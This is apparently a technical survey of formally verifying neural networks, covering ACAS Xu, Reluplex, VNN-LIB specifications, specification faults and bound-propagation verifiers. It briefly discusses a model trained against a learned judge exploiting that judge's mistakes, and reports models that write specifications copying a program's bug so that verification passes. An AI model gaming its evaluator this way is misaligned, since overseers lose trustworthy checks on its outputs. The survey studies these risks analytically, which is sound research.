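# Open problems in applying symbolic verification to modern AI systems

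## What symbolic verification is and what it needs

Symbolic verification uses logic or algebra to prove that a system has a stated property for every input in a given set. Many authors call it formal verification. A test runs the system on one input, whereas a symbolic method treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and covers all its possible values together. Chip makers use these methods routinely, and researchers have used them to prove the correctness of the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4. Neural networks and the systems built around them have been much harder to verify.

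### A program with one bad input

Suppose a function computes the absolute value of an 8-bit whole number x by returning −x if x is negative and x otherwise. The property to prove is that the result is never negative. This property is false, although it seems too obvious to need a proof.

Eight bits have 256 patterns, which represent the integers from −128 to 127 under the usual convention, two's complement. The leftmost bit is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for the rest. To negate a number, the machine flips every bit and adds one. The pattern for −128 is 10000000. Flipping its bits gives 01111111, and adding one gives 10000000 again, so negating −128 gives −128. The correct answer, +128, is outside the range. The function therefore returns a non-negative number for 255 of its inputs and a negative number for −128.

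A hundred random tests miss that input about two times in three. With 8 bits a tester can try all 256 values, but in the 32-bit version of the function the same fault occurs on one input in about 4.3 billion, and a million random tests have roughly one chance in 4,300 of hitting it. An experienced tester would catch this fault by trying the extreme values first, so the main problem is faults at inputs that nobody thinks to try.

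A symbolic check treats the eight bits of x as unknowns and searches for values that break the property by making the leftmost bit of the result 1. If x is not negative, the function returns x itself, whose leftmost bit is 0. If x is negative, its leftmost bit is 1, and the flip turns it into 0. Adding one can turn that bit back into 1 only if a carry passes through all seven lower bits, so they must all be 1 after the flip and 0 before it. The only input that breaks the property is therefore 10000000. These two cases cover all 256 inputs, and the argument would be no longer for 64 bits.

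An input for which the property fails, like −128 here, is a counterexample. If the programmer restricts the claim to inputs from −127 to 127, the same reasoning shows that no counterexample exists, which proves the claim.

### Model, environment and specification

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and the property to verify, Φ. The output is yes if S satisfies Φ in E, and no otherwise. A no typically comes with a counterexample. Some tools also provide a certificate with a yes, which a small independent program can use to confirm the result. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the traditional task as M ⊨ P, "the model M satisfies the property P", and adds E explicitly for systems that react to their surroundings.

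The model, the environment and the specification can each undermine the proof about absolute values. If the model uses mathematical integers, in which −(−128) is 128, the proof succeeds but does not apply to the program that actually runs. The environment is the rest of the software, which calls the function. If it never passes −128, the function is safe there, but the proof no longer applies if somebody later connects the function to a sensor that can produce −128, even if the function itself has not changed. The specification is the exact statement of the property and the inputs for which it must hold. It can be too weak to rule out a wrong function, since a function that always returns 0 is also never negative.

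A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a system meets a specification or to find an input that violates it. It is sound if it never claims to have proved a property that is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a violation. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, because a program that always answers "unknown" is also sound. Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed, so their proofs are reliable but they leave some true properties undecided.

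Most verifiers use methods from four families. A SAT solver searches for values of true and false that satisfy a logical formula, and an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic. A property holds if the solver can show that no values violate it. Abstract interpretation runs a program on whole sets of values, such as intervals, and keeps each set large enough to contain everything the program could produce. Model checking explores every state that a model can reach and checks the property in each. Theorem proving derives the property step by step from axioms, often with a person guiding a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq that checks every step. The bit-by-bit argument above is the kind a SAT solver automates. Abstract interpretation would have found the same problem, because negating the interval from −128 to −1 gives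 the interval from 1 to 128, and 128 does not fit into the type.

### Networks as programs that nobody wrote

A neural network is a program too, and a short one to describe. The kind that verifiers handle best is the ReLU network. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds them up, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons stand in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before:

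V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i)

Here V_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i is the table of weights, and B_i is the list of biases. The last layer usually has no ReLU.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) give a small example in *Reluplex*. Their network has one input x and two ReLU neurons, and it computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value again. They describe the output as always identical to the input, which is true for the inputs from 0 to 1 that they go on to examine but false for every negative number. If people can make this mistake with two neurons, they will not learn much about a network with three hundred by reading its weights.

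Programmers have a reason for each branch they write, and they can supply the intermediate facts that a proof depends on. Neural networks come without these reasons or facts. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) notes the common view of networks as programs that "emerge from data via training", with no person directing the computation. Training adjusts all the weights together until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody assigns a function to any individual weight, so a proof has to start from the numerical values alone.

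Usually nobody has written down what a neural network should do. Someone training a network to recognise pedestrians has many labelled photographs, but the labels give the right answer only for those photographs. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification of such a network would be. This is difficult to answer because people often use a network precisely when they can't write down the rule.

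### ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks largely escape that second difficulty, and researchers have returned to them ever since. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes as input the position and motion of an intruder relative to its own aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). Its designers computed the advisories in advance by dynamic programming, an optimisation method, and stored a score for every advisory in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table takes hundreds of gigabytes. A version reduced by a factor of 180 still covers 120 million situations and takes more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. Networks that approximate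 the table take less than 3 megabytes.

Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The designers split the last two into 45 combinations and trained a separate network for each, which leaves five inputs per network. The networks that became the standard test case have five outputs, one score for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. They have six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in all. The first hidden layer has 5 × 50 weights and 50 biases (300 parameters), the next five have 50 × 50 weights and 50 biases each (12,750 in all), and the output layer has 50 × 5 weights and 5 biases (255). Each network therefore has 13,305 parameters.

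Julian and colleagues tested a close variant of these systems, with 45 neurons in each layer, in 10 million simulated encounters. The rate of near mid-air collisions was 1.451 in 10,000, slightly lower than the table's 1.472. They still concluded that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in all possible states. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in terms of European certification guidance: no finite set of tests can certify correctness over a complete input space.

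Averages also don't show that the networks disagree with the tables most often in the encounters that matter, when the aircraft needs to turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 original networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it orders a turn. Not every mismatch is dangerous, since a strong left in place of a weak left counts as one. The certified system runs on the tables, and the networks remain a research approximation. They are attractive for verification because they are small and public, and because engineers who knew the domain could specify what counts as a correct answer.

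### Reluplex

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' SMT solver, could handle entire ACAS Xu networks. It treats the ReLU as a basic operation alongside linear arithmetic and decides whether a neuron is on or off only when necessary. In a test of eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The optimiser Gurobi solved three, and the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none.

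Katz and colleagues then tried ten properties that mattered to the application. The table lists seven of them, with Reluplex's total running time over all the networks it settled.

| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Similar conditions: clear of conflict is never the worst option | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
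| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | proved for 42 | 8 |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, a related case: never clear of conflict | proved for 42 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | proved for 1 | 5 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timed out on 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | counterexample for 1 | 11 |

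The three remaining properties each concerned one network, and Reluplex proved them all. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the table, which simulations had also found, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 arose because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The team decided that this behaviour was acceptable and that the error was in the specification.

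Reluplex is sound and complete as an algorithm, but the program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding errors meant its soundness was not guaranteed. The proved properties also concern only single advisories, so proving them does not show that an aircraft following the advisories for a minute will avoid the intruder.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. The original runs on the ACAS Xu networks took anywhere from seconds to days. The annual competition for network verifiers still uses these networks as a benchmark, now with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Yet *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls neural network verification an open problem.

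### The research agenda

Much of that problem was already on paper before Reluplex appeared. Seshia and colleagues first published their agenda in July 2016, as a white paper for a workshop on AI safety, and took most of their examples from driving. They listed five challenges:

1. Modelling the environment. Nobody can list all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic, let alone all the behaviour of the people in it. The traditional remedy is to allow the environment to do almost anything, and that produces so many spurious bug reports that the exercise loses its use.
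2. Specifying the property. This is hard even for conventional software, and harder for tasks like recognising a pedestrian.
3. Modelling systems that learn. A network has thousands of parameters or more, and it may go on changing as new data arrive, so that a proof about today's version need not hold for tomorrow's.
4. Building the computational engines. Verification of chips and software advanced because SAT and SMT solvers did. AI needs engines that also generate training and test data, and that can answer questions of degree as well as yes-or-no questions.
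5. Designing systems that are correct by construction. Training would have to aim at the specification from the start, and engineers would need a theory of how to combine learned and conventional parts, which did not exist.

In practice, an engineer first needs a property to prove. The next step is to prove it, first for a network small enough to follow by hand and then for larger ones, where computing time soon becomes the obstacle. Engineers can respond by training networks whose properties are easier to prove, or by accepting a statistical bound on how often failures occur instead of a proof. Even a complete proof about the network leaves gaps between the network and the world it acts in, and between the network as a mathematical object and the program that runs on the machine. Agents built on language models raise all these problems at once, in systems many orders of magnitude larger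 than ACAS Xu, though AI systems that write proofs may take over part of the work.

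## Stating the property to be proved

Most verifiers for neural networks expect a property in two parts. A precondition P selects the inputs that matter, and a postcondition Q states what must then be true of the outputs. For a network f, the claim is

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

and a counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. In most tools both conditions have to be linear, which means that they compare weighted sums of numbers with each other or with constants.

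### Local robustness

Local robustness is the property that a network's decision stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one. Suppose the network assigns class c to a photograph x̂, and write f_j(x) for its score for class j. The network is robust around x̂ at distance ε if

for all x: |x_i − x̂_i| ≤ ε for every i ⇒ f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every j ≠ c

The precondition describes a box with x̂ at its centre, in which each pixel may change by up to ε.

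Suppose a classifier with inputs x₁ and x₂ gives class A the score 2x₁ − x₂ and class B the score x₁ + x₂. Class A then leads by x₁ − 2x₂. At the input (0.8, 0.2) the lead is 0.4, and changing each input by at most ε can reduce it by at most 3ε. With ε = 0.1 the lead is always at least 0.1, so the classifier is robust at (0.8, 0.2). With ε = 0.15 the input (0.65, 0.35) is a counterexample to robustness, because class B has the higher score there.

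Cordeiro and colleagues instead define a network as robust if its whole list of scores moves by at most a distance δ. The two definitions are not equivalent, because a movement smaller than δ can reverse the decision when the top two scores are nearly equal, and the scores can move by more than δ without changing the decision when the top two are far apart. Engineers can therefore train a network for one definition and then fail to verify it against the other, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that such mismatches occur.

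Robustness is popular partly because any labelled photograph yields a property, without any knowledge of the task. But if the network misclassifies the original photograph, a proof of robustness shows only that the network misclassifies the whole neighbourhood. The formula also does not determine ε. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white and ε is 0.5, the box around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, so no network can be robust around two images that it classifies differently.

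### A rule from the domain

Property 3 of ACAS Xu is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Katz and colleagues turned this sentence into ranges for the five inputs. The software scales each input before passing it to the network, by subtracting a typical value and dividing by the size of the full range. For example, if the aircraft's own speed is 980 feet per second, the network receives (980 − 650)/1,100 = 0.3.

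| Input | Meaning | Range in Property 3 | Scaled range |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_0 | distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | −0.303531 to −0.298553 |
| X_1 | direction in which the intruder lies | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | −0.009549 to 0.009549 |
| X_2 | intruder's heading relative to own heading | 3.10 to 3.14 radians | 0.493380 to 0.5 |
| X_3 | own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |
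| X_4 | intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |

Write y_0 for the score of "clear of conflict" and y_1 to y_4 for the scores of the four turns. Since the lowest score wins, the property in logic is

for all x in these ranges: y_0 > min(y_1, y_2, y_3, y_4)

VNN-LIB is the standard format for such properties, and the annual competition for network verifiers uses it. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so its author has to negate the postcondition. In version 1.0 of the format, Property 3 looks like this, without the opening lines that declare the variables:

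```
(assert (>= X_0 -0.303531))
(assert (<= X_0 -0.298553))
; ... two such lines for each of X_1 to X_4
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The last four lines describe a network that ranks "clear of conflict" above every turn. If the verifier returns "unsat", no input satisfies all the lines, so the property holds. If it returns "sat", it also supplies an encounter in which the network gives the wrong advice.

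The formula is much narrower than the sentence. It replaces "directly ahead" with "within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead". It allows the intruder's heading to differ from head-on by up to 2.4 degrees to one side, but excludes the same deviation to the other side, where X_2 before scaling lies between −3.14 and −3.10. The aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart. The Reluplex proofs for 42 networks cover these encounters, but not an intruder 2,000 feet away.

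### Several inputs and several networks

Some requirements compare two runs of a network. A bank might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score when everything else stays the same. This is a monotonicity property, and with income as the first input it reads

for all x, x′: x₁ ≤ x′₁ and x_i = x′_i for every other i ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Equivalence compares two networks on the same input. An engineer who compresses f into a smaller network g may want |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε throughout a region, or only that both networks rank the same class first. Global robustness extends local robustness to every pair of nearby inputs. No useful classifier fully satisfies it, because inputs just on either side of the boundary between two classes get different answers. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a version that allows such changes near the boundary.

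VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express these properties directly, because it assumed a single network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that engineers worked around this by merging several networks into one file before verification. The verifier then could not reuse what it had computed for one copy of a network on another copy, and the merged file was not the one that ran in the product. Version 1.0 also had no way to refer to neurons inside the network or to specify the type of number. It had no official grammar, so tools accepted incompatible dialects. Cordeiro and colleagues needed a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB 1.0 to state a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics.

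Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, and the competition adopted it in 2026. A file can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs. The bank's requirement, for a network with two inputs, becomes:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network f-copy
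  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The "equal-to" line specifies that both declarations refer to the same model, so the verifier can transfer bounds from one to the other. The similar keyword "isomorphic-to" covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The author can also name an internal layer and constrain its values. The types make visible an old ambiguity about which arithmetic is meant. "float32" stands for the rounded arithmetic of real machines, while "real" lets the verifier calculate with exact numbers, but its proof may not hold for the running program.

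Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the competition's main track had a 2.0 version, and that tools fell back on 1.0 when they did not support a construct. They also say that 1.0 could not express linear constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues state that both versions offer the same arithmetic operations.

Users still have to negate the postcondition by hand in VNN-LIB 2.0. Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let them write the property as they would in mathematics, apply it to a whole dataset, and generate the low-level queries from it.

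### Properties without a formula

No formula defines which arrangements of pixels form a pedestrian. In principle, a specification for a neural network that processes camera images should cover exactly the images the camera can produce, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a collection of small boxes around the training images, within which each pixel may change by at most ε. If a pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels at the edges of the figure change by far more than a typical ε, so the new image falls outside the box around the old one. A proof of robustness for ten thousand photographs may therefore not cover another photograph of the same person.

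The difficulty is greater with text because most points in the box don't correspond to any input. A classifier first converts a sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, and most lists of numbers are not the embedding of any sentence. Researchers call this the embedding gap. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, illustrate it with a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. People can ask this in many ways, from "Are you a Robot?" to "Am i texting to a real human?". A verifier can prove that the classifier gives one answer throughout a box around the first question's embedding, but the box may contain almost no other sentences. Enlarging the box brings in more sentences but makes verification harder.

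Casadio and colleagues therefore built each region from variants of a sentence with similar meaning. They changed characters or words or rephrased the sentence, embedded all the variants, and enclosed the points in a rectangle, which they rotated to fit more tightly. Without rotation, a rectangle around two opposite corners of a square must cover the whole square, while a rotated one needs to cover only the diagonal. The wasted space grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In 30 dimensions, doubling a box's width in every direction multiplies its volume by about a billion. The new regions were easier to verify than plain boxes and better at capturing unseen sentences, partly because of their shape and partly because their size was better chosen. The competition's safeNLP benchmark grew out of this work.

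The regions depend on the quality of the variants. When the language model Vicuna rephrased a user's question about whether the chatbot was human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If that sentence's embedding lies inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels it.

### A learned judge as the specification

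For a general chatbot, the natural requirement is that every answer should be harmless, and "harmless" has no agreed formal meaning. Engineers can substitute a second learned model, a judge J, which takes an answer and returns a verdict. For a language model M the claim becomes

for all prompts p in a given set: J(M(p)) = "harmless"

This statement is precise, but a proof of it would hold only relative to J. Suppose J wrongly passes 1% of harmful answers in tests. A proof that all of M's answers pass does not limit harmful answers to 1%, because every answer M gives could be the kind J misses. The risk is greater if the developers trained M to satisfy J, because that training also rewards answers that exploit J's mistakes. For agents, engineers can sometimes avoid judging text by using temporal logic rules to restrict the order of actions.

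Recent measurements of judges come from the narrower task of deciding whether a formal statement means the same as an English one. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 3,234 such pairs in four formal languages. They scored a judge by averaging the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected, so guessing would score 50%. A judge that saw both texts in a single prompt scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the language.

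Judges can also become outdated. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge translations of mathematical statements into the language of the proof assistant Lean by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A later review found real translation errors in only 4 of the 54 statements GPT-5.2 rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review and so partly assessed its own work, although the researchers had validated the procedure against human labels.

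### How a correct proof can mislead

A specification is vacuously true if no input satisfies its precondition. Suppose an engineer enters the lower heading limit of Property 3 in degrees, as 177.6, but leaves the usual upper limit in radians, as 3.14. No number meets both conditions, so no counterexample exists, and the verifier reports the property as proved for any network. The engineer can catch this mistake by removing the conditions on the outputs and running the query again. If the answer is still "unsat", no input satisfies the precondition.

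Weak specifications are harder to notice, because some input satisfies the precondition and the proof establishes something. Negating robustness for a network with ten classes gives "some other class scores at least as high as c", which is nine comparisons joined by "or". Writing them as nine separate assertions, following the pattern of Property 3, joins them with "and" instead. The verifier then searches for an image on which c comes last, and a proof shows only that c, the correct class, never scores lowest.

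Amster and colleagues give an example from conventional software, a specification that requires a sorting program's output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Their benchmark includes 182 defective specifications for programs in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier accepts all of them.

A specification can also be a proxy, a property engineers can write down in place of one they cannot. Robustness is a proxy for correct perception, and J(M(p)) is a proxy for harmlessness. Strengthening the formula does not help in these cases, because there is no more accurate formula to aim for.

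### Checking the specification

Counterexamples can reveal errors in a specification, which is how the ACAS Xu team found the error in Property 2. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the developers of the seL4 kernel needed many rounds of revision to make their specification match the behaviour they intended. Reviewing counterexamples mainly exposes specifications that are too strict, because a system usually satisfies one that is too weak, leaving no counterexample to review.

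Deliberate mistakes can expose weak specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes two measures that need only test cases, each consisting of an input and its correct output. A specification is sound on the tests if it accepts every correct output. Its completeness is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, where the wrong outputs are made by altering the correct ones. For the sorting program, the input [3, 1, 2] has the correct output [1, 2, 3], which can be altered to give four wrong outputs: [1, 3, 2], [1, 2], [1, 2, 2] and the empty list. A specification that requires only increasing order, with repeats allowed, rejects just the first, so its completeness is one in four. If it also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, it rejects all four.

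This kind of automated check can find faults that experts miss. Lahiri reports a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common, which expert reviewers had rated as strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but did not require every shared element to appear in the result, so an empty list always satisfied it. The check found this fault and others that the reviewers had missed.

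The result still depends on the choice of tests and mistakes. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 language models to write pre- and postconditions for 40 small programs. They began with hand-written tests that exercised every branch of the programs, including 603 tests for the postconditions. When they added 1,662 automatically generated tests, some specifications that had passed turned out to be wrong.

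Amster and colleagues' own tool, claimcheck, needs no tests. One model translates the formal statement back into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. Separating the steps matters because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret the formal statement as describing sorting, even if it doesn't. The method scored 8.2 to 9.8 percentage points higher than the single prompt. But when the second model also saw the formal statement, the advantage almost disappeared for the strongest judge.

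All these checks suit conventional code better than networks, because they need either a requirement written in words or a source of correct outputs. The original table provides those outputs for ACAS Xu, but a pedestrian detector has no such table.

### From ordinary language to formal statements

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term intent formalization for automatically translating what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. This is difficult because requests can be ambiguous. Asked to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could return [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and only the user knows which is right. Lahiri describes a range of specifications, from single test cases to assertions that a program checks as it runs to logical contracts that a verifier proves for all inputs. At the far end, specifications written in special-purpose languages are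 complete enough to generate the program. One such system has produced verified parsers for 20 network protocol formats.

Asking the user well-chosen questions can help considerably. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems. Results are more modest when there is no user to ask. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models for large Java projects caught one in eight real bugs.

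Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, measured how much such postconditions leave out. They made about two dozen faulty versions of each of 420 Python and Java methods from open-source projects. On a single attempt, GPT-5 wrote postconditions that held for the correct code in 48.3% of cases, but that also rejected every faulty version in only 25.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 62.9% and 20.7%. In a sample of 50 missed faults, 78% involved loose conditions on the method's return value. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

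Specialised training has produced much higher scores. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to write Lean specifications for programming problems. They paired each specification with an executable version so that test cases could supply the reward. The share of problems for which at least one of four attempts passed the tests and satisfied several model judges rose from 14.3% to 84.3%, higher than for any frontier model they tested. Experts reviewed 300 of the problems that the team had prepared with checks of this kind and found errors in 21, and a proof attempt exposed one more. At that rate, about one in 14 accepted specifications is faulty.

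Models do worse when they are also given a program that may be wrong, which is the situation verification is meant for. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models requirements paired with C programs, without revealing that 903 of the 1,403 programs were faulty. A faithful specification should make verification fail on a faulty program. Each model produced a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Across the three models, a faulty program passed verification in 185 cases, 74 because the specification was too weak and 111 because the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification.

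These figures probably understate what the models can do, since the researchers switched off extended reasoning and could not classify many of GPT-5.5's more complex specifications. The copying is harder to dismiss, because verification encourages it. In one example from the study, a correct program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1 as the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure. A model given only the code repeated that formula as the postcondition, and the verifier proved it at once. A model also given the requirement followed its step-by-step definition of the figure, and the verifier could not complete the proof.

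## Proving a property of a small network

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The property to prove is that y is at most 2.5, which holds because the true maximum of y is 2. The inputs to the two ReLUs are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

### Interval arithmetic

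The method that needs the least computation passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU returns something between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but does not settle the question, since 4 is more than 2.5.

The bound is loose because z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, while z₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1. Interval arithmetic does not account for their shared dependence on x₂. One remedy is to split the range of x₂ into pieces and bound y on each piece separately. On a piece of width w the bound is 2 + w, so four pieces of width 0.5 give a bound of exactly 2.5, which proves the property. Proving that y is at most 2.01 would take 200 pieces, and no finite number would prove that y is at most 2. Splitting works best for networks with few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of pieces.

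### Linear relaxation

A ReLU is awkward to reason about because its graph bends at zero. If its input z is never negative, or never positive, over the set of inputs considered, the verifier can replace the ReLU with z or with 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, as both neurons are here. A relaxation encloses the bent graph between straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

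αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. With l = −2 and u = 2 it is 0.5z + 1, and adding the upper lines of the two neurons gives

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2

The two x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3. That improves on 4 but still doesn't prove the property. At the input (1, 0), for example, each ReLU returns 1, but its upper line allows 1.5.

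In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the neurons of each layer with lines until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line wherever a neuron has a positive weight and the lower line wherever the weight is negative. It needs l and u for every neuron, so it computes them first by the same method.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. Splitting on the sign of z₁ removes the first ReLU, because its output is 0 when z₁ is negative and z₁ otherwise.

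| Case | Bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 | 3 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |

The verifier proves the property immediately for the case where z₁ is negative. In the other case, the bound is still 3, at the input (1, 1), where z₂ is 0 but the relaxation allows the second ReLU to return 1. The verifier splits that case on the sign of z₂ and gets a bound of 2 in both subcases. These three cases cover the whole square, so y is at most 2 and the property holds.

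Suppose instead that the property is that y is at most 1.5. Every bound above exceeds 1.5, but this doesn't refute the property, because a loose bound can exceed the limit even when the property is true. To refute it, the verifier needs an input whose output exceeds 1.5, and it can use the bounds to choose inputs to try. The expression x₁ + 2 is largest at x₁ = 1, so the verifier can run the network on an input with x₁ = 1, such as (1, 0). The output is 1 + 1 = 2, so (1, 0) is a counterexample. If such guesses fail, the verifier can still decide whether the property holds by splitting. Once it has fixed the sign of every unstable neuron, the network is a linear function within that case. Linear programming, the standard method for maximising a linear function under linear constraints, then finds the function's exact maximum and an input that reaches it.

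### How α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, computes linear bounds on graphics processors and combines them with branch and bound. The α in its name stands for the slope of the lower line. The property y ≤ 2.5 needs only upper lines, so a different one shows the effect better: that y is never less than x₁. Using the lower lines,

y − x₁ ≥ α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ − x₁ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂

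If each slope is 0 or 1, the smallest value of the right-hand side on the square is −1, and the verifier would have to split. If both slopes are 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, and the verifier proves the property without splitting. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for good slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any time without losing soundness. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN optimises the bounds on the inner neurons together with the bound on the output.

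The β makes the bound account for the condition that defines each case of a split. Suppose the verifier splits the same property on z₁ and considers the case z₁ ≥ 0. There y − x₁ equals x₂ + ReLU(z₂), which is at least αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂. The smallest value of this lower bound over the whole square is −1 for every α, so the split seems to have made the bound worse. But the minimum lies at (−1, −1), where z₁ is −2, so this input is outside the case. Checking each case with a linear programming solver would take the condition into account, but slowly. α,β-CROWN subtracts βz₁ from the bound, with β at least 0. Since z₁ is not negative in this case, the subtraction can only lower the bound, so the bound stays valid. With α and β both 0.5, the terms cancel to 0, which proves the case. The verifier optimises β together with α.

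Even with the best slopes, the relaxation treats each neuron separately. At (1, 0) it allows both ReLUs to return 1.5, although their true outputs never add up to more than 2. A cutting plane is an additional linear inequality that the real network always satisfies but the relaxation can violate, such as ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2. This inequality is enough to prove the property here. In a deep network, it would restrict two hidden neurons and tighten the bounds on all the layers after them. An extension called GCP-CROWN adds such inequalities to the bound computation, and another, BICCOS, derives them from cases that the verifier has already finished. For example, if no counterexample exists with neurons 3 and 8 on and neuron 11 off, the verifier can exclude that combination from the remaining cases. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver, which treats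 each neuron's on/off state as an integer variable.

### SMT-style and set-based verifiers

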